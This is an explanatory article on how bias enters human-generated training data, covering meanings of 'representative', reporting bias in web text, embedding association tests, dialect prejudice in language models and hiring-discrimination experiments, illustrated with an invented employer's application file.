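# Bias in human-generated training data and how to test whether a dataset is representative before use

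## What bias and representativeness mean for a dataset

In machine learning, a computer program derives its rules from examples, called training data, instead of receiving them from a programmer. When the task concerns people, the examples are mostly records that other people made in their ordinary work, such as job applications and the decisions on them, loan files, arrest reports, medical notes and web pages. These records reflect the habits of the people who made them, and a program trained on them tends to repeat those habits in new cases. Anyone who plans to train a system on a dataset therefore has reason to ask whether it is biased and whether it is representative. Both words have several meanings, and two people can disagree about a dataset simply because they are using different ones.

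### How a model learns from examples

A hypothetical employer wants to train a tool to screen job applicants. It has 10,000 past applications, 38% of them from women. Each has a label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, which here is either "invited" or "not invited" to interview. The employer expects 46% of future applicants to be women. Those future applicants are the target population, the people on whom the employer will use the tool.

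In outline, to train a model, a developer first turns each application into a row of values, such as years of experience, degree subject and postcode, and codes its label as 1 for an invitation and 0 for none. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a row into a score. A training procedure measures the total error between the scores and the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, repeating until the error stops falling. The developer then applies the formula to new applications, which have no label yet, assuming that they resemble the old ones.

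Suppose the procedure measures error as the squared difference between score and label. For past applications with the same row of values, the single score *s* that minimises the sum of (*y* − *s*)² over their labels *y* is the average label. Since the labels are zeros and ones, this average is the share of those applicants who got an invitation. With enough data, a flexible model's scores therefore approach the rate at which past recruiters invited applicants with those values. If recruiters turned away applicants with a gap in their employment, giving such applicants low scores minimises the error, and no step in the procedure tests whether the recruiters had a good reason.

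In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that a developer would want a model to learn that smoking is associated with cancer, but might not want it to learn the stereotype that girls like pink. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell such patterns apart, because the difference depends on social norms and moral judgement. Greater accuracy does not help. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that models reproduce unfair patterns to the extent that they predict well.

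Deleting the sensitive column often leaves the same information in other columns. For example, the age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, which makes it a proxy variable, a recorded variable that stands in for another. Barocas and colleagues point out that this age also indicates how much experience a programmer has, so an employer who discards it loses information relevant to the job.

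### Statistical bias and societal bias

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, a rule for estimating a quantity from data. If θ is the true value and *T* the estimate, the bias is E[*T*] − θ, the difference between the average estimate over many repetitions and the true value. Delivery forecasts that are consistently a few hours too early are biased in this sense. Random error falls on both sides of the true value and shrinks as more records are collected, but bias from a faulty collection method remains. According to Chasalow and Levy (2021) in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, the rival pollster George Gallup blamed the public failure of the *Literary Digest* polls in the 1936 US election on misplaced faith in sample size.

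Strictly speaking, only estimates computed from a dataset can have statistical bias, not the dataset itself. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this but extend the term to cover a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, whether the mismatch comes from the choice of cases or from errors in measuring them. They distinguish this from societal bias, which refers to objectionable social structures that the data may record accurately. For example, if the authorities could measure crime perfectly, the data would have no statistical bias but would still reflect unjust social conditions, including choices about what counts as a crime.

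A dispute over life insurance in the 1880s involved both statistical and moral objections to the use of data. American insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They defended this with the 1870 census and other data, which showed higher mortality among African Americans, as would be expected so soon after slavery. Chasalow and Levy recount that the insurers' opponents replied that mortality could change, so figures from the slave era might misdescribe the present. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were correct. The first objection concerns statistical bias and could be settled with newer data, while the second is a moral claim that data can't settle.

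Statistical bias without injustice is more familiar. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) describe a factory that trains a maintenance model on readings from badly calibrated sensors. The model's predictions are wrong, but they do no injustice to any social group. Emory and Grossman also hold that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but the insurance case counts against this claim. They define statistical bias as inaccuracy or inefficiency in a model or its data, and a correct mortality table has neither, although insurers could use it to discriminate. This matters in practice because, on their view, a dataset that passed every accuracy check could not be a source of discrimination.

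Societal bias is also harder to establish, because it depends on a view of how things ought to be. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) notes that Mitchell and colleagues compare the actual world with the world "as it should and could be" without defining the latter, and that defining it would require a philosophical account of justice. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), whether a dataset contains historical bias depends on whether one assumes that groups are equal in underlying potential or accepts the measured differences between them as legitimate. Two auditors could therefore agree on every number in the employer's file and still disagree about whether it is biased. Outside figures can in principle settle a dispute about statistical bias, but settling one about societal bias also requires an argument about how things ought to be.

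### Three points of entry

Bias can enter a dataset through the choice of people in it, what someone recorded about them, and the past conduct that the record describes. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls roughly these three sources representation bias, measurement bias and historical bias.

The first entry point produces selection bias, which is error that arises because some members of the target population were more likely than others to enter the dataset. It often goes unnoticed because nobody deliberately excluded anyone. Boston once collected data on potholes through a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, and districts with many elderly residents had fewer, so the data partly reflected phone ownership. Selection bias also occurs in lending, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lent them money.

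Recording errors do the most damage when they differ between groups. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that historically borrowed and repaid through informal channels. A credit file that counts only bank loans understates how reliably their members repay. When such errors affect the label, they are called label bias. Changes to the categories on a form can also mislead. A 2017 *New York Times* analysis tracked Black and Hispanic enrolment at American colleges from 1980 to 2015, but the "multiracial" category appeared only in 2008. Barocas and colleagues ask how many students who would once have ticked "Black" or "White" ticked the new box instead. Some of the apparent trend may therefore reflect the new category.

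A complete and correct record can also describe unfair conduct. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* guidance classes this among "world biases", separate from "data biases", and warns that it remains even when sampling is sound and accuracy is high. In the invented file, "not invited" accurately records what a recruiter did, whether or not the recruiter judged the applicant fairly.

The pattern in the data seldom shows how the bias entered. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that a skewed selection of people can create correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other variables that look very like the traces of past discrimination. If women in the employer's file had a lower invitation rate than men, recruiters might have undervalued them, the strongest female candidates might have applied elsewhere, or the application form might have had no place for some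 of their experience. These explanations call for different remedies, and choosing between them requires provenance, the documented history of where the data came from and what people did to them.

### What "representative" can mean

In 1895, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed studying a population through a representative part of it. One critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Statisticians came to accept sampling, but they never settled on one meaning of "representative". William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four articles on the term in 1979 and 1980, and *Statistics and language* counts nine definitions in them, all in common use. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) applied a version of that list to 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences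 in 2021. They found that 12 of the papers used the word, or the idea, as unsupported praise. Four of the more substantial senses matter for training data.

In the classical sense, whether a sample is representative depends on how it was selected. Early writers wanted every member of the population to have nearly the same chance of entering the sample. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work helped loosen this requirement, and by 1945 the statisticians Hansen and Hauser, whom Langer Research quotes, required only that each member have some chance and that the chance be known. Known chances make it possible to correct for unequal selection. If a survey draws one man in ten and one woman in five, each man in the sample counts as ten and each woman as five. Any single sample may still differ from the population by chance, but the method protects against systematic error, even on characteristics that nobody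 measured, provided that the people drawn take part. Most training data lack this protection because they are by-products of some other activity and nobody knows the chance that each item had of being included.

In a second sense, a sample is representative if it has the same proportions as the population. This is probably what most people picture. A sample can match the population on a handful of characteristics, but not on all of them at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would leave the employer fewer than ten applications per combination on average. Twenty produce more than a million, nearly all of which must be empty. Someone therefore has to decide which characteristics count. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends a version of this sense in which a representative sample is balanced on all relevant features, so whether a sample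 qualifies depends on which features are considered relevant.

Coverage, the third sense, means that every relevant kind of case appears often enough to learn from and to test on, whatever its share of the population. Improving coverage can make a dataset a less accurate miniature of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard showed this with census data on 195,665 working Californians, from which they repeatedly drew samples of 31,306 to train a simple model of income. One type of sample was a miniature that mirrored the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another, designed for coverage, favoured people who were unusual in the data. The miniature predicted better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83, but the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). The coverage sample also reduced a measure of disparity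 in predicted income involving White and Native American residents from 0.24 to 0.16. Native Americans make up 0.9% of the Californian data, so a miniature of 31,306 people contains only about 280 of them. The experiment used one simple type of model and one survey, and this way of sampling helps a small group only if its members are unusual on the recorded variables.

The fourth sense is fitness for a purpose. After their survey and experiments, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard concluded that a sample can be representative only in relation to an aim. Similarly, under draft European aviation guidance, data are measured against a distribution that the developer prescribes for the system's intended operation, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Proportions alone can be a poor guide to fitness. In *Predictive Representativity*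 (2025), Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues found that skin-cancer classifiers did worse on darker skin even though the training images roughly matched the skin tones of patients in the source population.

### Representative of what, and for what use

The employer's file gets a different verdict under each of these senses.

| Sense of "representative" | The 10,000 applications, as a guide to future applicants |
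|---|---|
| Known chance of inclusion | Fails. People chose for themselves whether to apply, and nobody knows the chances. |
| Miniature | Fails on sex if the match must be close: 38% women against an expected 46%. Other characteristics need their own comparison. |
| Coverage | Probably adequate for women (3,800) and men (6,200) as wholes. Smaller groups, such as older women in technical posts, may be nearly absent. |
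| Fitness for a purpose | Depends on whether the tool should predict whom recruiters would invite or who would do the job well. |

Whether the file is representative also depends on the population it is meant to describe. If it holds every application the employer received in the period, it describes past applicants exactly, and a manager can use it to report how many women applied. It describes future applicants less well, because a file of the same size with the expected proportions would contain 4,600 women rather than 3,800. How much that shortfall matters depends partly on whether the additional 800 women will resemble those already in the file. The file contains no record of suitable people who never applied, and it may describe them even less well.

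No sampling method can collect data from the future, so the employer's 46% is a forecast and may be wrong. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" is rarely enough on its own. A usable claim for the employer would be that the file matches expected future applicants in sex, age and occupation closely enough to train a tool that ranks applications for interview. Someone could check that claim and find it false, which they could not do if the employer said only that the data are representative.

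## How written text carries the biases of the people who produced it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people wrote for other purposes, including news reports, encyclopedia articles, novels and forum posts. This text can affect systems that seem unrelated to it. If the invented employer uses a ready-made language model to score covering letters, the scores will depend on what people wrote on the web as well as on the 10,000 past applications. Web text is a poor sample of the world, partly because some people write far more than others and partly because writers choose what to mention.

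### Who writes

Publishing on the web takes time, an internet connection and some confidence that readers will welcome the result, and some people have more of these than others. Developers often use text from Reddit and Wikipedia as training data. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites older studies suggesting that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. Dialects also differ in how much they are written on the web and how much of that writing passes developers' filters. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

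This is selection bias, and it affects the content of the text as well as the quantity. When few members of a group write, a larger share of what a model learns about them comes from outsiders, some of them hostile. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Mock Ebonics", in which other people parody speakers of African American English. A parody can contain many of the same words as a sincere message in the dialect, so a model that learns from word patterns cannot reliably tell them apart.

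### Reporting bias

Even if everyone wrote equally often, how often text mentions events would not match how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias. In phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times but "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

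Their comparison shows how often crashes happen beside how often text mentions them. The crash figures are for the United States in 2006, but the web text covers other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of crashes in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
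| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as aeroplanes. Someone who judged only by how often text mentions each kind of crash would probably think flying was more dangerous.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg but seldom that he has two. They also write about what interests or matters to them, whether or not it is common. Red hair is much rarer than brown, yet the web text contained 383,000 mentions of red hair and 595,000 of brown.

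Reporting bias also affects descriptions of people. A writer who expects surgeons to be men may write "a female surgeon" for a woman but "a surgeon" for a man. An analyst who counts the phrases "female surgeon" and "male surgeon" could then conclude that most surgeons are women, precisely because writers assume most are men. Reporting bias can therefore hide a stereotype as well as spread one, depending on which words the analyst counts.

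Collecting more text of the same kind does not correct reporting bias, because the additional writers leave out the same things. The bias causes errors when someone uses the text as evidence about the world, but it is not always a problem. A program that analyses grammar, for example, relies on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in sentences, not on how often cats actually meow.

### Repetition

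Fiction and entertainment follow conventions about who does what, and each work that follows them adds examples to the record. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) cites a content analysis of American prime-time television and family films in which 80.5% of the characters with jobs were male. In a set of films from several countries, women made up 15.7% of the doctors.

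Exact copying has a similar effect, even though it adds no new authors. Song lyrics appear on thousands of pages, and a program that counts every copy treats one writer's sentence as thousands of observations. Gordon and Van Durme describe a knowledge-gathering program that stored the claim "Lies may be true" because it repeatedly misread the title of the film *True Lies*. They suggest giving more weight to distinct sentences than to raw counts. This removes copies but not a stereotype that a thousand authors have each put in their own words.

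People can also pass on biases they have absorbed from what they read and see. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Some first searched Google Images for a picture of someone in the occupation, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. Participants who had picked a picture of a woman estimated the average age as 1.75 years lower than the control group did, and those who had picked a man estimated it as 0.64 years higher. If such people later write about these occupations, the distortion could enter future training text, although the experiment did not test this.

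### From neighbouring words to associations

The simplest way to find a stereotype in text is to count how often two kinds of word appear in the same sentence. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, did this with gendered words and the names of occupations. The method is crude, because a sentence like "He went to the doctor" counts as a mention of a male doctor even though the doctor could be a woman.

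A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that gives its position in a 300-dimensional space. In one common method, a program removes a word from a sentence and predicts it from the surrounding words. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example "please put the ____ on the table", where the missing word is "knife". After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right word more probable. "Fork" and "spoon" fit many of the same gaps as "knife", so over billions of sentences the vectors for the three words end up close together.

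Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because a word's position depends on the words that typically surround it, "engineer" can end up nearer to "he" than to "she" even if no sentence states that engineers are men. Directions in the space also represent relationships between words. Subtracting the vector for "England" from the vector for "London" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "France" from "Paris". The same arithmetic produced the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", which *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) quotes from earlier work.

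Most modern language models are first trained to predict words in existing text, where the correct answer is whichever word the author wrote. If nine in ten passages that call a nurse "he" or "she" use "she", a well-trained model will give "she" a probability close to 90% in similar passages, whatever the real share of women in nursing.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, devised a way to measure such associations, the Word Embedding Association Test. The test takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as two groups of occupations, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male and female terms. For any word *w*, the association score is its mean similarity to the first attribute set minus its mean similarity to the second:

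s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that *w* lies closer to *A*. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The following example of the calculation uses invented similarities. Let *X* be "engineer" and "mechanic", *Y* be "nurse" and "librarian", *A* be "he" and "man", and *B* be "she" and "woman".

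| Word | Mean similarity to "he" and "man" | Mean similarity to "she" and "woman" | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| mechanic | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.48 | −0.18 |
| librarian | 0.32 | 0.42 | −0.10 |

The mean score is 0.18 for *X* and −0.14 for *Y*, a difference of 0.32. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.163, so *d* = 0.32 ÷ 0.163, or about 1.96.

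The test checks whether chance could produce such a gap by splitting the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counting how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Four words can be split in only six ways, so even a perfect separation could arise by chance one time in six. With sixteen words there are 12,870 possible splits, enough to give a convincing result.

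The effect size, *d*, measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, not how far apart their scores are. It cannot exceed 2 when the sets are the same size. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.96, so a value close to 2 may reflect small but very consistent differences.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to an embedding that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that compares how quickly people sort words under different pairings of categories. In the embedding, men's first names were closer to career words such as "salary" and women's were closer to family words such as "wedding", with an effect size of 1.81. The effect size for human subjects was 0.72, but the two figures are not comparable because the first describes variation among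 words and the second describes variation among people. Flowers were also closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were.

Caliskan and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences of the result for names with a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. The program would give a review a higher score if the actor it mentioned had a European-American name rather than an African-American one, even if the rest of the review were the same.

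Results in one language may not hold in another. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries.

### Reporting inequality and exaggerating it

An association between nursing and women in text might reflect that most nurses are women. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in some occupation. Text is accurate on this point if about 30% of the workers it portrays in that occupation are women, and it exaggerates the inequality if only 10% are. Telling these cases apart requires an outside figure for the real share and a measure of how strong the association in the text is.

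For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues compared each word's association with female terms against the percentage of women in that occupation, according to 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They also compared the associations of first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, with census records and found a correlation of 0.84. So the text held a good deal of accurate information about who does which job.

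The correlation shows that the embedding ranked the occupations roughly correctly, but not whether the text exaggerated the differences between them. If the real shares of women in three occupations were 30%, 50% and 70%, and the text portrayed them as 10%, 50% and 90%, the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, found that the real share of women in occupations accounted for 46% of the variation in how strongly those occupations leaned towards female words in an embedding trained on Google News. Occupations with nearly equal numbers of men and women showed no measurable lean. Garg and colleagues took this as a sign that the embedding matched the size of the real differences as well as their direction. The result rules out a uniform tilt towards men, but evenly mixed occupations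 would also show no lean if the text exaggerated every difference by the same factor.

They also examined embeddings trained on American books and other texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. An occupation with a given gender lean in the embedding had about the same share of women in every decade, and the average lean towards men shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these occupations. The adjectives most closely associated with women also changed, from "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910 to "maternal", "morbid" and "artificial" in 1990. Old text may describe its own period fairly well but still give a model an outdated picture of the present, just as slave-era mortality figures could mislead an insurer in the 1880s.

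Another test by Garg and colleagues suggests that the news text exaggerated real gender differences between occupations. Online workers rated how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. When the researchers used both these ratings and the actual shares of men and women in each occupation to predict the embedding's gender associations, the ratings remained a strong predictor and the actual shares added nothing detectable. The text apparently followed people's beliefs about occupations more closely than who works in them. However, beliefs and actual shares are closely correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the online workers may not have been typical Americans.

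Age is a cleaner test of bias, because the census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, including Google results for 3,434 social categories such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and found women portrayed as younger than men throughout. They then matched 867 of the categories to census occupations and compared ages by industry. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the images showed men as older.

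The same distortion appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages, the more strongly a category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Caliskan and colleagues reported a similarly high correlation for occupations, but theirs linked the text to a real statistic, whereas this one links two associations inside the model. Census data on occupations show no corresponding relationship between the share of women and the typical age, although the comparison is not exact because the categories include social roles that are not jobs.

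Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. On average, résumés under women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than those under men's names. When the model scored the résumés, it rated older men highest, but it rated young women above young men.

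Some of the evidence on images is consistent with accurate data about a different population. On the film site IMDb, where the researchers knew the celebrities' true ages, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men. That gap may correctly reflect film casting, but it becomes an error when a model generalises from film stars to accountants.

A current model can match local opinion about gender roles when asked directly, yet favour men when it writes about people in those roles. Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then put the same question to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The five general-purpose models' answers tracked local opinion well, with an average correlation of 0.81. When the researchers asked the models to write a film scene, podcast or other piece of media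 about a person in the same role, the main characters were much more often men. The average shift was 0.72 points towards men on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

The shift towards men brought the models close to the roughly three-to-one ratio of men to women in film and television. It was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but English prompts about the three countries outside the United States produced a much smaller shift that could have been chance. Kazemi and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with models absorbing the conventions of human-made media, but they did not trace it to particular training texts. A tendency to pick the typical person every time would also exaggerate differences, but it would make nurses more female as well as engineers more male, so it does not by itself explain an overall shift towards men.

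A model can also over-represent women, so testing only for over-representation of men can miss a bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public, write English-language stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. In nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers screened, the model made characters female more often than 2025 US labour statistics would suggest, even before the later training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

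Some exaggeration comes from training rather than from the text. Gadhia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thaler and colleagues, who found that an earlier OLMo model's output amplified the links between gender and occupation in its training text. Comparing a model's output with labour statistics therefore measures the combined distortion of text and training. Measuring how much the text contributed requires examining the text itself.

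### Judgements of people who speak a dialect

Text is full of judgements about whether a group is intelligent or trustworthy, which can't be checked against labour statistics. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for such judgements without a reference figure. They inserted 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a Standard American English translation of each, into sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. Since the meaning stayed the same, any difference came from the dialect. They got broadly similar results with unmatched tweets, where topics could also differ.

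Twelve language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English most strongly with adjectives that were almost all negative, such as "lazy" and "ignorant". These adjectives were closer to the stereotypes that Americans reported about African Americans in a 1933 survey than to those in later surveys up to 2012. When the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly, most of the models produced much more favourable adjectives. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that it was not due to a general bias against non-standard writing.

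The associations also affected models' decisions in imaginary trials where a defendant's statement was the only evidence. The preprint by Hofmann and colleagues reports that models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English.

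Two statements with the same meaning give the same grounds for conviction, so these differences are not an accurate reflection of an unequal world. It is harder to establish whether the models exaggerated human prejudice. Their associations were more negative than any in the surveys, but survey respondents were asked openly about African Americans and may have concealed their views. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to web text, arguing that developers filter out open racism but miss racism tied to a dialect. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training text.

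Studies from 2026 find that the problem persists in newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favoured a Standard American continuation even after text in African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, most of the gaps were small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, the gaps generally widened, and the average effect size for DeepSeek-V3 rose by about half. A tool that ranks job applicants against each other makes a similar comparison, although covering letters usually contain less dialect than tweets.

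## How employment records carry the biases of past decisions

Employment records come from a series of decisions about particular people, and each decision determines who appears in the next set of records. By the time an employer has performance ratings to train a model on, decisions by applicants, recruiters and managers have each excluded some people.

### From vacancy to leaving date

The first gaps in employment records arise before anyone applies. An employer that advertises at a few universities, or asks staff to tell their friends, hears mainly from people connected to those universities or staff, and its files hold nothing about people who never heard of the job. Others hear of a job but decide not to apply. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the reasons, which include long or unpredictable hours and a lack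 of role models. If few women applied for a post, the applications alone do not show whether the advertising, the hours or something else kept them away.

Recruiters often screen applications quickly. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a study in which recruiters of software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and another in which hiring managers paid less attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. A rejection may therefore mean only that nobody read the application closely. An ethnographer also found that recruiters at elite professional services firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. According to research that Braun and colleagues cite, the gap between majority and minority applicants is wider in job offers than in callbacks.

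After people are hired, their next records are usually their managers' ratings. One study cited by Li and colleagues found that managers wrongly judged women to have less potential within the firm. If promotion depends on such ratings, the promotion records repeat the error. An employer who sees that ratings and promotions agree may take this as confirmation that the ratings were right, even though the promotions were based on them.

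Developers can use countable measures instead of opinions. Raub (2018), in *Bots, Bias and Big Data*, mentions sales, production time and length of service as ways to define a "good" employee. These measures still depend partly on how the employer treated people. A salesperson with a poor territory sells less, and someone who resigns after the firm passes her over for promotion has a shorter length of service. A model trained to predict length of service would then give lower scores to applicants who resemble her.

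Applicants' work histories also bring other employers' decisions into the file. Braun and colleagues describe an experiment in which employers called back inexperienced Black applicants less often, which left them with less experience and contributed to gaps in later hiring. The seemingly neutral "years of experience" column therefore partly records whom earlier employers were willing to hire.

### Experiments on who gets a reply

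Real applicants differ in many ways at once, so a gap in invitation rates between groups could have several causes. In a correspondence experiment, researchers avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names, so that the groups have the same qualifications on average. A difference in replies too large to be chance must come from how employers reacted to the names.

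Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, tested hiring at 108 large companies drawn from the Fortune 500. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different US county, and to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. One in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. They also randomised the applicants' sex, age, schooling and work history. In the end they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

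Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of about two percentage points equals 9% of the contact rate for Black names. It is smaller than in most earlier American experiments, perhaps because very large firms discriminate less.

The gap varied widely between companies. After allowing for chance, Kline and colleagues estimated that it had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than 5% of the companies it identifies.

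Sex made almost no difference on average because some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and these biases cancelled out. The gap between men's and women's invitation rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. A software vendor that pooled records from many such companies could find equal invitation rates for men and women even though many of the decisions were discriminatory.

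Figures for single companies are less certain. WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* reports that the car retailer AutoNation contacted presumed white applicants 43% more often than presumed Black applicants, and the car-parts seller Genuine Parts 33% more often. With at most about a thousand applications per company, chance can inflate the most extreme results. Kline, Rose and Walters therefore graded 97 of the employers in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), using a method that allows for chance. They estimated an average contact gap of 24% at the firms with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best, so a national average is a poor guide to how biased one employer's invitation records are.

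Gaps in callback rates also vary by type of job. In 2016 and 2017, before Kline and colleagues began their study, Braun and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. They published their analysis in 2026. In management occupations, callback rates for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18% to 28% below the rate for white men. For Black men, the shortfall was 5.1 percentage points in management but only 1.7 in office and administrative work.

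Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a job leaves to the recruiter's judgement. They randomly gave some of their fictitious applicants a sales internship or a combination of programming and data skills. In jobs that employers can screen by fairly objective criteria, these credentials narrowed the callback gap by about four points, roughly enough to close it. In jobs that rely more on judgement, they raised callbacks without narrowing the gap. Because the type of job was not random, some other difference between the jobs could explain the contrast. Still, an employer who pools clerical and managerial applications may be mixing fairly reliable labels with much less reliable ones.

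Two experiments reported in 2026 tested for bias against other groups. *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (Dolan, 2026) describes a German study with more than 10,000 applications. Trans women who disclosed their identity received about 10% fewer positive responses, as did those whose photographs showed male-coded facial features. Applicants with both signals received 32% fewer. *Věková diskriminace na trhu práce se týká lidí i ve středním věku* ("Age discrimination in the labour market affects even the middle-aged"), published in Magazín M, describes a Czech experiment by researchers at Masaryk University and the deputy ombudsman. Each additional year of age lowered a middle-aged applicant's chance of a positive reply by an average of 0.3 percentage points.

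These experiments measure only the employer's first response, and only for the jobs and signals the researchers chose. They show that invitation records can contain discrimination, so it is reasonable to suspect it in any given file, but they do not establish that a particular employer discriminated.

### The invented employer's invitations

In the invented file of 10,000 applications, 30% of the men and 30% of the women were qualified. Past managers invited 90% of the qualified men, 70% of the qualified women and nobody else.

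| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,200 | 3,800 |
| Qualified | 1,860 | 1,140 |
| Invited | 1,674 | 798 |
| Qualified but not invited | 186 | 342 |
| Invitation rate | 27% | 21% |

Managers invited 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of the men and 0.30 × 0.70 = 21% of the women. If the developer treats "not invited" as "unqualified", the label is wrong for 342 of the 3,002 rejected women (11%) and 186 of the 4,526 rejected men (4%). This is label bias because the error rate differs systematically between the groups.

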